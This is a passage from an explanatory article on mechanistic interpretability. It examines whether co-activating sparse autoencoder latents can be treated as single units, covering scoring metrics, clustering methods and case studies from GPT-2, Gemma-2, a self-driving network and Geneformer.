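# Whether co-activating features in neural networks can be treated as single units

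## What is a feature, and what does it mean to treat several as one unit?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by examining the computations inside it. Researchers usually begin by breaking the network's internal activity into features, which are properties the network itself represents, such as "this text is in Korean" or "this word names a colour". A large language model may represent a great many features, and some regularly become active together. Whether researchers are justified in giving such a group one name and treating it as a single unit depends on what a feature is, how they find features, and which of several different claims they mean by "single unit".

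### Tokens, layers and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer contains an attention module, which carries information from one token's position to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the numbers at each position separately. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream. At any point in the stack, the numbers at one token's position form an activation vector, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number.

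A neuron's output is a single entry in the MLP's activation vector. Some neurons come close to representing one property, but many others are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

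The leading explanation is superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) notes that the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore give each feature its own direction across many neurons. The drawback is interference, which means that when one feature is active, others with overlapping directions look slightly active too. Interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because few are then active at once and a nonlinear function can cut off small spurious values. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network represented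 only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), notes that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, and a small calculation by Bricken and colleagues shows why. The calculation uses one neuron that is either on or off and four mutually exclusive features, each predicting a different next token. If the neuron fires for one feature, the average prediction loss is about 0.8; if it fires for two, the loss falls to about 0.7. Training would therefore favour a neuron that fires for two features, even though nothing is in superposition.

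### The sparse autoencoder

If features lie along directions that no single neuron picks out, researchers need some way to recover those directions from the activation vectors. Their usual instrument is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that they train to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent. In the notation of Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, an encoder computes how active each latent is and a decoder rebuilds the vector:

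$$f(x) = \sigma(W^{enc}x + b^{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{dec}f(x) + b^{dec}$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, $f(x)$ is the list of latent activations, the $W$s are learned weight matrices and the $b$s are learned offsets. The function $\sigma$ prevents negative activations; the simplest choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Latent $i$ is active when $f_i(x) > 0$. It then adds its decoder direction $d_i$, which is column $i$ of $W^{dec}$, to the reconstruction, scaled by $f_i(x)$. Dictionaries usually have many more latents than $x$ has entries. For example, Bricken and colleagues studied an MLP of 512 neurons with dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents.

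Training minimises a loss with two main terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The squared distance penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The sum, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises total activation, which pushes most latents to zero on any one input. Designers normally fix the length of every decoder direction at one, because the SAE could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking its activations and lengthening its directions, without using fewer latents. A common alternative, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest activations for each input.

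Three latents in a two-dimensional space are enough to show the machinery at work. Let the decoder directions point 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad d_2 \approx (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad d_3 \approx (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

Let the rows of the encoder matrix be the same three vectors and the offsets be zero. For $x = (2, 0)$, the encoder computes 2, −1 and −1. The two negative values are interference. ReLU sets them to zero, giving $f = (2, 0, 0)$. The decoder then outputs $2d_1 = (2, 0)$, which equals $x$.

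The sparsity penalty is needed because these three directions add up to zero. Activations of (3, 1, 1) therefore decode to the same vector as (2, 0, 0), and reconstruction accuracy can't distinguish them. The penalty favors (2, 0, 0) because its activations total 2 rather than 5. Vectors that combine two directions are reconstructed less accurately. For $x = 2d_1 + 2d_2$, which is roughly (1, 1.73), the encoder returns (1, 1, 0) and the reconstruction is only half the proper length, because each direction lowers the other's activation. Whether two or more latents co-activate, meaning that they are active on the same token, thus depends partly on the dictionary and on the penalty that shaped it.

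Real SAEs also leave a remainder. According to the survey *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), when researchers inserted a dictionary of 16 million latents into OpenAI's GPT-4, the model's prediction loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) calls the two terms of the loss, reconstruction and sparsity, only a proxy for the researchers' goal of interpretability, so an SAE can score well on both without its latents being meaningful.

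### Latents are not features

A latent is an entry in a trained dictionary, while a feature is a property that the network represents, whether or not any tool has recovered it. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction, defining a latent as a learned encoder-decoder component and a feature as something that such a component may capture.

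Latents and features need not match one to one. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found that latents that are active unusually often tend to form pairs pointing in opposite directions, and that each pair reconstructs one direction in the residual stream. A single latent could cover only one side of such an axis, because activations cannot be negative. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) models an SAE as a fixed number of latents distributed among features, so one feature may receive several.

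Published work does not keep to this vocabulary. Elhage and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions of a feature: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They tentatively preferred the last. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines features as directions that correspond to interpretable concepts, while Barez and colleagues prefer any geometric structure whose activation both predicts a concept and causally influences it, which can include curves and planes. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses the word for a unit of the SAE itself. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, use it for the number that a single latent computes. Joshi, Mueller and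 colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, list neurons, directions, dictionary elements and components of circuits among the current meanings, then adopt their own purely geometric definition.

Some of the variation in definitions is harmless, but the definition affects both what it means to claim that certain features form one unit and what evidence the claim needs. Bricken and colleagues left open the more basic question of whether networks are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

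### Ablation and steering

To find out what a latent does, researchers intervene on it. Ablation sets chosen latents to zero during a run to see what changes. If $F$ stands for everything the network computes between the activation vector and the output, then the effect of removing latent $j$, in the formula that Suvorikova and colleagues use, is

$$e_j(x) = F(x - f_j(x)\,d_j) - F(x)$$

Removing a group of latents means subtracting all their contributions at once. Because $F$ is nonlinear, the effect of removing the group may not equal the sum of the effects of removing its members one at a time.

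Steering raises or lowers chosen latents to change a model's output in an intended way. Peng and colleagues recount the best-known case, in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of their models. They manipulated it to produce a chatbot that mentioned the bridge in every answer.

### Four claims about a group

Any set of latents that a stated rule picks out is a group. A unit is a group that people may properly describe, explain and intervene on as a whole. Someone who promotes a group to a unit could be claiming any of the following:

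- *Joint activation*: the latents are active together more often than chance. If one latent is active on 10 per cent of tokens and an unrelated one on 20 per cent, they will coincide on about 2 per cent anyway, so only an excess over that figure counts.
- *Joint encoding*: the latents together carry one quantity, such as a position on a scale, that no member carries alone.
- *Joint use*: the rest of the network responds to the group as one thing.
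- *Recurrence*: the same members come together again in other kinds of text and other tasks.

Smoke and sirens show that joint activation can hold when the other three claims fail. In a city the two occur together far more often than chance, because fires give off smoke and bring fire engines. But they do not encode one quantity, since you can't judge how far away the engine is from the thickness of the smoke. People also respond to them differently, shutting their windows against smoke and pulling over for a siren. And the pairing does not hold in every setting, since a garden bonfire makes smoke without bringing sirens, and an ambulance on its way to a heart attack sounds its siren where there is no smoke.

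The red and green lamps of a traffic light never shine together, so they fail the test of joint activation. Yet they jointly indicate who may go, and drivers respond to them as a set. The opposed pairs that Sun and colleagues found in networks seem similar, since the two latents in each pair represent opposite sides of a single axis. A search that starts from co-activation could miss such groups.

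Suvorikova and colleagues give part of this gap a mathematical form. They compare latents from two SAEs trained at the same place in a network, though the algebra applies equally to two latents from one dictionary. Overlap in activation and likeness of direction, they prove, do not constrain each other: two latents can be active in perfect proportion on every input while their decoder directions stand at right angles, and two latents can share a direction without ever being active together. Their result on causal effects bears more closely on units. If the rest of the network acted as a fixed linear map $J$, the similarity between the effects of removing two latents would be

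$$s_{caus} = \rho_{act} \cdot \cos(Jd_j,\ Jd_k)$$

where $\rho_{act}$ is a co-activation score between 0 and 1, and the cosine compares the two decoder directions after $J$ has carried them through to the output. Weak co-activation puts a ceiling on the similarity. Perfect co-activation guarantees nothing, because the cosine can still lie anywhere from −1 to 1, so two latents that always fire together may push the output in unrelated or even opposite directions. In a real network the formula is only an approximation. It also measures something slightly different from joint use: a lock uses the cuts of a key together although each cut lifts a different pin.

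Joshi and colleagues, drawing on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation, state that observing two things vary together does not justify a claim about what would happen if someone changed one of them. Counts of co-activation are only observations, so they can't support the claim that a network uses features jointly. That claim is about the effects of changing the features, and supporting it requires ablation or steering.

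### Units in the network and objects in the input

Suppose a model that describes pictures is given one of a red square beside a blue circle, and its latents for red, square, blue and circle all become active. Red and square are properties of one represented object, meaning a thing in the input to which the network attributes several properties. This does not make the red latent and the square latent a unit, because the same four latents would fit a blue square beside a red circle equally well.

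*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) uses philosophers' distinction between the vehicle of a representation, the internal component that does the representing, and its content, the thing or property it is about. People use the word "feature" for both. Whether latents form a unit is a question about vehicles, separate from the content question of whether red and square belong to the same object.

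The same network can appear to have two co-active features or a single one, depending on the choice of dictionary. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square would activate two of them. A larger SAE might learn nine latents, one for each combination, so a blue square would activate only one. The sparsity penalty favours the nine-latent solution even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

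### What depends on the choice

Anyone who labels latents has to decide whether to label them separately or as a group. In the usual automatic procedure, as Peng and colleagues describe it, a language model receives texts on which a latent is strongly active, along with texts on which it is not, and has to name the concept that the first set shares. If several latents jointly carry one quantity, separate labels will describe fragments of it. A single label is misleading if the latents merely occur together, like smoke and sirens, because it implies that they form a unit. A confident label is weak evidence either way. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which 82 per cent of random directions and 80 per cent of real coordinates received confident descriptions.

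Researchers face the same decision when they draw circuits, which are graphs of how information flows through a network to produce a behaviour. Merging several latents into a single node, called a supernode, makes a crowded graph readable, but it can also add a path that does not exist in the network. If an earlier component feeds only one latent in the group and a later component reads only from another, the merged graph still shows information flowing from the earlier component to the later one.

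In steering, grouping features wrongly changes what the model writes. Someone who raises the smoke and siren features together to make a story smokier will also get fire engines, and someone who raises only one of several latents that together represent a quantity may change that quantity only partly. Peng and colleagues summarise a large comparison in which Wu and colleagues (2025) steered with the single latent that best predicted each concept, and prompting and fine-tuning both worked better. The comparison doesn't show whether a well-chosen group of latents would have done as well as those methods.

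## How are features grouped by co-activation, and what do the groups contain?

Researchers must decide which latents belong to a group before they can explain or steer it. They usually start by counting how often each pair of latents is active at the same time. This counting involves several choices that the network does not determine, and these choices affect which groups appear and how large they are.

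### From activations to a graph

Researchers run a large sample of text through the model and its SAE and record how active each latent is on each token. They then binarise the record by replacing each activation with a yes or a no, depending on whether it exceeds a cut-off. Zero is the simplest cut-off, but very weak activations may be noise. In 2024 Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom therefore used a cut-off of 1.5 when they grouped latents from GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) describes a method that gives each latent its own cut-off, based on how strongly it usually fires.

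Studies also use different windows of text to decide whether two latents are active at the same time. Clarke and colleagues required both to be active on the same token. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) required only that both be active somewhere in the same block of 256 tokens. A latent for opening brackets and a latent for closing brackets may never be active on the same token, but both will be active in almost any 256 tokens of computer code. Wide windows therefore tend to group latents that share a topic, while narrow ones tend to group latents that respond to the same word.

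Many researchers discard some latents before counting co-activations. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, studied a network that plans a car's path from a camera image. They kept only latents that were active on between 0.5 and 50 per cent of driving scenes, which left 258 of 384. Very rare latents provide too little data for a reliable score, and very common ones coincide with almost everything. However, discarding the common ones loses useful information, because Sun and colleagues found that such latents serve a function in language models and are not training noise. Clarke and colleagues discarded tokens instead. In Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google, many latents fired together on the marker that opens each text, and these coincidences obscured the others until the researchers excluded such markers.

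The joint counts fill a square table with one row and one column for each latent. A dictionary of 16,000 latents has about 128 million different pairs. Researchers convert each count into a score that adjusts for how often each latent fires overall. They then build a graph with latents as nodes and scores as edge weights, remove the weak edges, and identify groups from the edges that remain.

### Scoring a pair of latents

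Raw joint counts mostly reveal which latents are common. To correct for this, let $N$ be the number of tokens, $n_i$ and $n_j$ the numbers on which latents $i$ and $j$ are active, and $n_{ij}$ the number on which both are. Four widely used scores are:

$$\text{Jaccard} = \frac{n_{ij}}{n_i + n_j - n_{ij}}, \qquad \text{overlap} = \frac{n_{ij}}{\min(n_i,\ n_j)}$$

$$\phi = \frac{N n_{ij} - n_i n_j}{\sqrt{n_i(N-n_i)\,n_j(N-n_j)}}, \qquad \text{PMI} = \log_2 \frac{N n_{ij}}{n_i n_j}$$

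Jaccard similarity is the number of tokens on which both latents are active divided by the number on which at least one is. The overlap coefficient divides the same number by the number of tokens on which the rarer latent is active. Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to yes-or-no data. It is 0 for unrelated latents and 1 for latents that always fire together. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the number of tokens on which both latents are active with the number expected by chance, and it rises by one bit each time the ratio between them doubles.

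Three invented pairs, all counted on 10,000 tokens, show how far the scores can disagree:

| Pair | Active on | Both active | Expected by chance | Jaccard | Overlap | Phi | PMI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rare latents | 100 and 80 | 60 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 6.2 |
| Two common latents | 5,000 and 5,000 | 3,000 | 2,500 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| A general latent and a specific one inside it | 1,000 and 50 | 50 | 5 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 3.3 |

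For the rare pair, Jaccard is 60 / (100 + 80 − 60) = 0.50. By chance, the two features would fire together 100 × 80 / 10,000 = 0.8 times. The observed 60 is 75 times that, and log₂ 75 is 6.2.

The common pair scores just below the rare pair on Jaccard similarity, even though its two latents coincide only a fifth more often than chance. On PMI it scores far below the rare pair. The general and specific latents, which could be one for days of the week and one for Tuesday, have the lowest Jaccard similarity in the table but the highest overlap. Their phi is almost the same as the common pair's, although 0.21 is the highest phi possible for latents with these two frequencies. Cutting every edge with a Jaccard score below 0.1 will keep the common pair and remove the general and specific pair, whereas cutting every edge below 1 bit of PMI will remove the common pair and keep the other.

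Clarke and colleagues chose Jaccard similarity partly because it gives little weight to pairs in which one latent is active on all of the other's tokens as well as on others. This makes it well suited to finding latents that are active in the same places, but poorly suited to finding hierarchies.

PMI has a different weakness, which is that a single coincidence can produce a high score. If two latents are each active on only one token out of 10,000, and it is the same token, their PMI is 13.3 bits, more than twice that of the rare pair. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, guarded against chance links by comparing the scores with those from shuffled data, and kept a link only if shuffling would produce one as strong less than once in a thousand times.

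All four scores are low for latents that are rarely or never active together, like the red and green lamps of a traffic light. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses normalised mutual information, which can be high for such pairs because it measures how much one latent's state, active or inactive, reveals about the other's. Two latents that are each active on half the tokens and never together would score 1, the maximum. This advantage nearly disappears for sparse latents. If each is active on 1 per cent of tokens and they are never active together, the score is about 0.002, because they would rarely coincide by chance anyway.

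### Does the choice of score matter in practice?

Li and colleagues compared five scores on the same data. They ran 50,000 documents from the Pile, a large public collection of text, through Gemma-2-2b and an SAE with about 16,000 latents, then grouped the latents using each score. Three of the scores were Jaccard, overlap and phi. The fourth, the Dice coefficient, is twice the joint count divided by the sum of the two separate counts, and it always ranks pairs in the same order as Jaccard. The fifth, the simple matching coefficient, is the share of text blocks on which two latents are both active or both inactive. Because sparse latents are both inactive on most blocks, two latents that are active on 100 and 80 blocks out of 10,000, and never on the same one, still score 0.98.

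When Li and colleagues used phi to divide the latents into two groups, one group fired mainly on code and mathematics and the other on ordinary English. When they divided them into three, the English group split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for long scientific papers. The code and mathematics group appeared with all five scores, so this broad division does not depend on which of them is used. It may be due in large part to the 256-token window, which favours grouping latents that occur in the same kind of document.

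The researchers then tested whether latents that fire together also have similar decoder directions. They grouped the latents again by direction alone and measured how well the two groupings agreed. They also trained a simple classifier to predict a latent's co-activation group from its direction. Phi gave the best results on both tests. The result of the first test was 954 standard deviations from a null model with shuffled group labels, and the result of the second was 74 standard deviations from one with random directions.

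Co-activation and direction are almost certainly related in this SAE, but these numbers don't measure how closely. With thousands of latents, even a weak relationship would lie many standard deviations from chance. Kendiukhov measured a similar effect in a different kind of model and found it tiny. Latents in the same group were barely more alike in direction than latents in different groups, with a standardised difference of 0.075 (0.2 is conventionally considered small). Phi's success is also narrow, because Li and colleagues judged the scores by their agreement with geometry, and a group could be a unit even if its members point in different directions.

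Unlike the comparison by Li and colleagues, a more direct test uses groups whose membership the researchers already know. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) takes three latents each for colours, days and temperature, chosen with the help of labelled examples, and tests which measures recover the groups. The best were conditional co-activation, the probability that one latent is active given that another is, and the Ising coupling, which estimates the direct link between two latents after allowing for links that run through others. Neither similarity of direction nor correlation between activation strengths recovered the groups. The sample was small, at nine latents.

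### From a graph to groups

Different algorithms can divide the same graph into different groups. For example, a graph of six latents might have edges between every pair of A, B and C, edges between every pair of D, E and F, and a single edge from C to D.

The simplest method is to use the graph's connected components as the groups. Two latents belong to the same group if a path of edges connects them, so all six form one group. A and F are both in it even if they have never been active on the same token.

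Leiden, a community-detection algorithm, typically searches for the division with the highest modularity. This score compares the share of edges that fall inside groups with the share expected if the edges ran at random:

$$Q = \sum_c \left[\frac{L_c}{m} - \gamma\left(\frac{d_c}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $m$ is the number of edges in the graph, $L_c$ is the number of edges inside group $c$, and $d_c$ is the number of edge ends attached to its members. In a weighted graph, sums of weights replace these counts. The researcher chooses the resolution $\gamma$, often 1, and higher values favour smaller groups. With $\gamma = 1$, putting all six latents in one group gives a modularity of 1 − 1 = 0. Splitting them into two triangles gives 2 × (3/7 − 1/4), or about 0.36, so the algorithm would split them.

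Spectral clustering, which Li and colleagues used, requires the researcher to fix the number of groups in advance. According to *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025), the algorithm uses eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the graph to place each node in a space of a few dimensions, then sorts the points into the chosen number of clusters. If the researcher chooses two groups, the six latents will divide into the two triangles, but with three the algorithm has to break up a triangle even though nothing in the graph justifies the split.

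Leiden-type algorithms also depend on chance, because they visit nodes in a random order. *No Clustering, No Routing* runs Louvain, the algorithm from which Leiden was developed, 100 times with different random seeds and keeps the division with the highest modularity. The paper studies neurons rather than latents, but the method applies to both. It produces a good division but does not show how much the other 99 differed from it.

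Thresholds can matter even more. Gagvani and colleagues scored pairs of latents from their driving network with phi, took connected components and ignored any with fewer than three members. They repeated the analysis at three thresholds:

| Minimum phi for an edge | Groups | Largest group | Smallest group | Latents in no group, out of 258 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1 | 238 | 238 | 20 |
| 0.35 | 4 | 64 | 27 | 97 |
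| 0.40 | 6 | 43 | 3 | 130 |

At a threshold of 0.20, chains of weak links joined almost all the latents. At 0.35, there were four groups, which corresponded to slow straight driving, fast straight driving, left turns and right turns. Raising the threshold to 0.40 trimmed these groups and added two more of three latents each. Gagvani and colleagues also ran an algorithm that maximises modularity without a threshold, and it gave 94.3 per cent of the latents the same label. The four groups therefore do not depend on one particular threshold, although nearly 100 of the 258 latents lie outside them.

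People usually check a group by looking at the inputs on which it is most active, but these can leave out most of what the group's members do. In the study, the 50 scenes that most strongly activated the merged group of 238 latents all showed a car meant to go straight ahead, even though the group mixes latents for turning with latents for driving straight.

When the researchers assigned each scene to its most active group, they recovered the intended route with 98.3 per cent accuracy. This is less surprising given that the network receives the route (left, right or straight on) as an input. Its inputs also include speed, through four seconds of the car's past motion. The groups therefore show that the latents preserve these distinctions just before the network plans its path, but not that the network discovered them.

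*SAE-Xplainers* (2026), which concerns extreme weather and other Earth events, groups latents with similar written rules before counting how often they fire together, rather than starting from a graph of co-activations. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) looks for groups that extend across several layers of a network.

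### Small groups in language models

Clarke and colleagues studied whether the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can safely be interpreted one at a time. They examined SAEs of seven widths, from 768 to 49,152 latents, trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small, along with SAEs for several layers of Gemma-2-2b. They scored the co-activation of each pair of latents by Jaccard similarity and linked pairs that scored above a threshold. Each connected component counted as a group, and they raised the threshold until no group had more than 200 latents. Most latents were independent, and a small fraction formed groups.

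To see what a group contained, the researchers collected passages that activated its latents and recorded only those latents' activations. They plotted the results with principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which the points vary most. In Gemma-2-2b, they searched by eye through groups of five to seven latents for ones that made sense, so their examples show what groups can contain but not how common each kind is.

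One group in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b fires on the word "of" in phrases about amounts. Its members include a latent for "some of" and a latent for "all of", and both are active on "most of". When the "some of" latent is stronger, the phrase tends to be something like "many of", and when the "all of" latent is stronger, it tends to be "almost all of". This is good evidence of joint encoding, because placing a phrase on the scale from some to all requires both activations.

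The evidence is only correlational, because Clarke and colleagues did not change the two activations to see whether the model would treat "many" as "almost all". The degree of mixing also depends on the SAE. They used one with about 80 latents active on an average token, but in a sparser SAE for the same layer, with about 22 active, they found a similar group with much more distinct categories.

A group of eight latents in GPT-2 Small contains one for each day of the week and a hub linked to the other seven. GPT-2 has separate tokens for a word with and without a space before it, and the hub is active when the space is missing. For example, "Friday" without a space activates the Friday latent and the hub about equally. The hub's role is clear only when it is examined alongside the other latents. Alone, it looks like a second latent for Tuesday, so an automatic labelling system given only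 the hub would probably call it "Tuesday" and miss what it contributes on the other six days. Clarke and colleagues found similar hubs for British rather than American spelling, for words ending in "ist" rather than "ism", and for singular rather than plural nationalities.

Each day latent is easy to interpret separately and fires only on its own day. The day latents are in one group because each coincides with the hub, and without the hub the group would probably split into seven pieces. The missing space holds the group together, even though a person would naturally name it "days of the week". The months show how fragile this arrangement is. They have the same kind of hub, but their group lacks the latent for May, which exists in the SAE but has no strong link to any other latent.

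Five latents in a later layer of GPT-2 Small respond to different uses of "how": degree ("how difficult this issue is"), manner ("how doctors can ethically...") and questions about a state or condition ("how are you?"). Clear cases mostly activate the latents for one use, while ambiguous ones such as "how I train you", which could belong to a question or a statement, activate several at once. A group in Gemma-2-2b behaves similarly on possessives, with latents for named people, for people in a general role such as "the sellers", and for inanimate things.

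Clarke and colleagues suggest that this co-activation may reflect the model's uncertainty between readings. If so, the latents represent competing readings, and their joint activity means something different from that of "some of" and "all of". Steering all five "how" latents upward would then push the model towards several incompatible meanings. Co-activation counts alone can't distinguish competing latents from complementary ones, because both can have high Jaccard scores.

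One group of number words in the first layer of Gemma-2-2b covers "two" to "ten" but leaves out "one". To check whether the clustering was at fault, Clarke and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds the direction in activation space that best identifies number words. The latent for "one" matched this direction better than the group's members did, but it seldom fired when they did, so no threshold would have fixed the omission. They suspect absorption, in which a general latent stops firing where a more specific one has taken over its part of the signal.

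### Wider dictionaries, fewer groups

Co-activation became rarer as the SAEs grew wider, and the groups became fewer and smaller. The share of latents that belonged to any group also fell, then levelled off. Clarke and colleagues found this encouraging because it suggests that latents in large SAEs are easier to interpret separately.

A larger SAE may show less co-activation because it has a single latent for a combination that a smaller SAE splits between two, as in Leask and colleagues' example of colours and shapes. In that case, the fall in co-activation doesn't show that the network's features are more independent than they seemed. Clarke and colleagues raise this possibility for five latents they found in GPT-2 Small, whose activations vary with a character's position in a web address. They note that a larger SAE might have a separate latent for each position, in which case the five-latent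 arrangement may not reflect the network at all.

Group sizes are also harder to compare across SAEs because the researchers raised the threshold separately for each SAE until the largest group had at most 200 members. The same Jaccard score could therefore count as a link in one SAE but not in another. The fall in co-activation does not depend on that threshold, so it is the more reliable result.

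This work dates from 2024 and covers two small models. The newer studies extend the approach to other kinds of network and add checks that it lacked, such as Gagvani and colleagues' comparison of thresholds and Kendiukhov's use of shuffled data. *Anatomy of Post-Training* uses groups as a fixed set of categories for describing training data. It keeps the strongest 1 per cent of links, applies the Leiden clustering algorithm and drops groups with fewer than four latents, which leaves 814 groups.

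### Parents and children

O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for hierarchies of features. They trained SAEs on embeddings of 272,000 astrophysics abstracts and 153,000 computer science abstracts, where each embedding is a single vector summarising a whole abstract. In this study, two latents co-activate when both are active for the same abstract.

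They kept only latents that a language model could describe accurately, and divided the number of times two latents fired together by the number of times one of them fired. For the general and specific latents in the table of invented pairs, dividing by the specific latent's 50 firings gives 1.0, the highest possible score, while Jaccard gives 0.05. They dropped links below 0.1 and reduced the graph to a maximum spanning tree, which keeps the strongest links that connect the latents without forming a loop. They then pointed each remaining link from the more frequent latent to the rarer one. A "feature family" is a general parent and the more specific children below it. The researchers removed the parents and repeated the process to find smaller families inside the larger ones.

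Typical families had five to seven members. In astrophysics, parents fired with their children about 7 to 12 times as often as the children fired with one another, depending on the SAE. In computer science the ratio was between 1.2 and 3.5. A ratio of 1.2 is weak evidence of a hierarchy, because the children fire with one another almost as often as with their parent. Part of the pattern also comes from the method, which links common latents to rare ones and so produces parents and children from any data. The high ratios in astrophysics are better evidence, because the method does not by itself stop children from firing together.

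When a family does have this structure, its members are seldom all active at once, just as a book under a library catalogue heading falls into only one or two of the subdivisions. O'Neill and colleagues raised or lowered all of a family's latents in the embedding of a search query and had a language model judge how the search results changed. Adjusting families was about as accurate as adjusting single latents. Lowering a family worked better than asking a language model to rewrite the query, but raising one did not. The researchers suggest that removing a topic means removing everything under it, whereas someone who wants more of a general topic does not need more of every subtopic.

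This experiment shows that feature families can be useful for controlling search. It does not show that a network uses the features in a family jointly, because the embedding goes straight to a search system that compares vectors, and no later network layers process it.

### Modules with hundreds of members

The groups in Kendiukhov's study are far larger. The main model, Geneformer, was trained on gene activity from about 30 million cells, and each of its tokens represents a gene. Kendiukhov trained an SAE with 4,608 latents on each of its 18 layers and counted co-activations at about 4 million token positions. Scoring pairs with PMI and applying Leiden at a resolution of 1 produced 141 modules, 6 to 12 per layer. They contained 96 to 99.5 per cent of the latents that were ever active, so the average module had nearly 600 latents.

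The modules in the first layer correspond to cell division, immune signalling, metabolism, protein production, protein quality control and the cell's internal skeleton. Modules in deeper layers have broader themes, including cell differentiation and the response to stress. scGPT, a second model with a different design, yielded 5 to 7 modules per layer.

Kendiukhov argues that this division into modules is not trivial, since random co-activation would give an undifferentiated graph. The modules' biological themes support the argument, but knowing which module a latent belongs to reveals little about that latent. About half of Geneformer's latents match no entry in the standard biological databases. Between 95 and 98.5 per cent of these unexplained latents share a module with explained ones. This is weak evidence that they have a biological meaning because, as Kendiukhov points out, such overlap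 is almost unavoidable when a handful of modules contains nearly all the latents.

Another of Kendiukhov's experiments bears on where the modules may come from. It used data from cells in which biologists had suppressed one gene at a time. Suppressing 92 of the 100 genes tested produced a significant change in at least one latent. Forty-eight of the 100 were genes for transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. The latents that changed matched the genes that the factor is known to control in only 3 of those 48 cases. Kendiukhov concluded that the model had learned which genes are active together and very little about which genes control which. The experiment tested individual latents rather than modules, but modules built from joint firings could easily reflect the same patterns of joint gene activity. Dividing cells make many proteins at once, so latents for those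 proteins will fire together however the model uses them.

Some researchers count how often features fire together because the counts reflect the data. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* uses these counts to find patterns in Chatbot Arena, a public collection of conversations with chatbots, and reports that offensive language tends to occur with narrative stories. This pattern is a property of the conversations and would exist even if a network handled offensiveness and storytelling entirely separately.

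## How do superposition and the autoencoder distort co-activation?

Researchers want to know which features a network activates together, but they can only observe which SAE latents fire together. Two latents may fire on the same token when only one of the corresponding features is active, and two features may always be active together while their latents never fire together. Some of these errors arise because the network stores features in overlapping directions, and others arise from the loss that SAE training minimises.

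### Interference can make an unrelated latent fire

When features have overlapping directions, an encoder's reading for one picks up some of the others. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, write the reading for feature $i$ as follows, for an autoencoder that encodes and decodes with the same directions:

$$\hat{f}_i = \sigma\Big(\|w_i\|^2 f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \langle w_i, w_j\rangle f_j + b_i\Big)$$

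Here $f_i$ is the true strength of the feature, $w_i$ is its direction, $b_i$ is an offset and $\sigma$ is a function such as ReLU. The first term is the signal, and the sum is the interference. Every other active feature contributes to the interference in proportion to its overlap with $w_i$.

Two overlapping directions can produce a false positive. Let $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Both have length 1, and their overlap is 0.6. If only the first feature is active, with strength 2, the activation vector is (2, 0). An encoder with these same directions and no offsets computes 2 for the first latent and 1.2 for the second. ReLU removes only negative numbers, so both latents fire.

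A higher threshold doesn't solve the problem. An offset of −1.3 would keep the second latent at zero in this case, but if the first feature had strength 3, the second latent would still reach 1.8 − 1.3 = 0.5. The same offset would also hide the second feature whenever it was present with strength 1.

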